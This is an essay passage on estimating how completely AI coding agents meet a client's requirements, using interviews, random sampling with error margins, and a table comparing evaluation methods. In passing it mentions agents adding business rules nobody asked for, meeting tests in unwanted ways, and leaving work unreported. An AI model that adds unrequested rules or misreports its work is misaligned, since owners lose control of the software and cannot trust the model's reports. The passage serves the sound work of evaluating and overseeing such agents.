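First, someone lists the requirements, each small enough to be either met or not. The written ones come from the spec. To find the rest, an interviewer talks to the manager, preferably asking about particular cases, as TiCoder does, because people can't easily list what they take for granted. The interviewer might ask what should happen if a customer pays twice, or if a clerk closes the window halfway through an invoice. The list has to be final before the manager tries the program. Otherwise the manager could add requirements they had just seen the program fail, and the estimate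 would come out too low.

Next, the interviewer draws requirements at random. Someone who hasn't seen the test results or the agents' reports tries each one in the program and records "met," "not met" or "couldn't tell." The manager is the best judge if they have the time. The estimate should be a range, with the low end counting every "couldn't tell" as not met and the high end counting every one as met.

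Say the list has 600 requirements, 480 from the spec and 120 from the interview, and the judge checks 60 of each. All the tests pass. The judge finds that the program meets 57 of the 60 written requirements but only 42 of the 60 unwritten ones. (These figures are made up.) Written requirements are four fifths of the list, so the estimate is

0.8 × 57/60 + 0.2 × 42/60 = 0.76 + 0.14 = 0.90

and the margin of error, at 95% confidence, is

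1.96 × √(0.8² × 0.95 × 0.05/60 + 0.2² × 0.70 × 0.30/60) ≈ 0.05

The program therefore does about 90% of what the manager wanted, give or take five points. The two parts should be reported separately because 95% and 70% require different fixes. The agents did well with what they were given, so the manager should spend the next week on the spec.

Judging the 120 requirements at 15 minutes each takes 30 hours. A random sample needn't grow with the program, so a project the size of Bun would need about the same number of judgments, whereas reading its code would take one person more than a year. The accounts of the Bun port and Carlini's compiler don't include such an estimate.

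A clean result is easy to overrate. If a share v of all requirements is violated, the chance that 60 random ones are all fine is (1 − v)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean sample leaves plausible:

v = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

So even if the judge finds no violations in 60 requirements, the true rate could be as high as about 5%, or nearly 30 of the 600. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the sample size, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 requirements with no violations.

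Some requirements, such as never billing the wrong person, would be disastrous to fail even once. If 40 of the 600 are like that, the judge should therefore check all 40 and sample only the others. This is the same idea as FrontierCode's blockers, and it stops a program that gets the colours right but leaves out invoices from scoring 90%.

The estimate also depends on how complete the list is. To check this, a second interviewer could talk to the manager independently and make a second list. If half of the unwritten requirements on the second list are missing from the first, the first is far from complete. Even if the lists match, the first could still be incomplete, because both interviewers may have failed to ask about the same thing.

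A sample of requirements also won't reveal rules the agents *added*, because those rules aren't among the requirements. To find them, an agent could list every business rule in the finished code and where each one appears. The manager would then look at 60 of them chosen at random and say which they wanted. A manager who reads "discard duplicate refund requests" will know at once whether they asked for it. The agent may leave some rules off its list, so this would give a minimum estimate of how many were added.

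### Methods and points of loss

In this table, "yes" means that a method is well suited to finding that kind of loss, not that it will find every case.

| Method | Wanted but not written | Written but not tested | Tested but met in an unwanted way | Not reported, or not read | Added without being asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | no | partly | yes, if they take another route | partly | no |
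| Differential tests | yes, if the old program did it | yes, for the inputs tried | partly | partly | partly |
| Mutation testing | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Scoring each requirement | no | yes | partly | partly | no |
| Maintainers' verdicts | partly | partly | yes, in small changes | partly | yes, in small changes |
| Random sample after an interview | yes, if the interview brings it up | yes | partly | partly | only with a second sample of the code's rules |
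| Ablation of a library | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Audit of agents' transcripts | no | no | partly | yes | partly |

None of the rows measures wishes that the owner of a new product hasn't discovered yet. The manager may learn only in December that they need a yearly statement for each customer, and no interview in June would have brought it up. Krieger's repeated drafts can uncover such wishes sooner, but they don't show how many remain undiscovered.

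Rare errors are almost as hard to find. A requirement may hold on every case the judge tries but fail for one customer in 50,000.

A third weak spot is detecting additions in a large codebase. Maintainers notice them in a 17-line change, but nobody has shown that checking a sample of an agent's list of rules would reveal them in a million lines.

Poor design can also do the owner serious harm without violating any requirement they could name today. FrontierCode's criteria catch some poor design in single changes. *SWE-Maintain* took the right approach by following agents through three consecutive tasks, but the owner of a billing program may expect to keep changing it for ten years.
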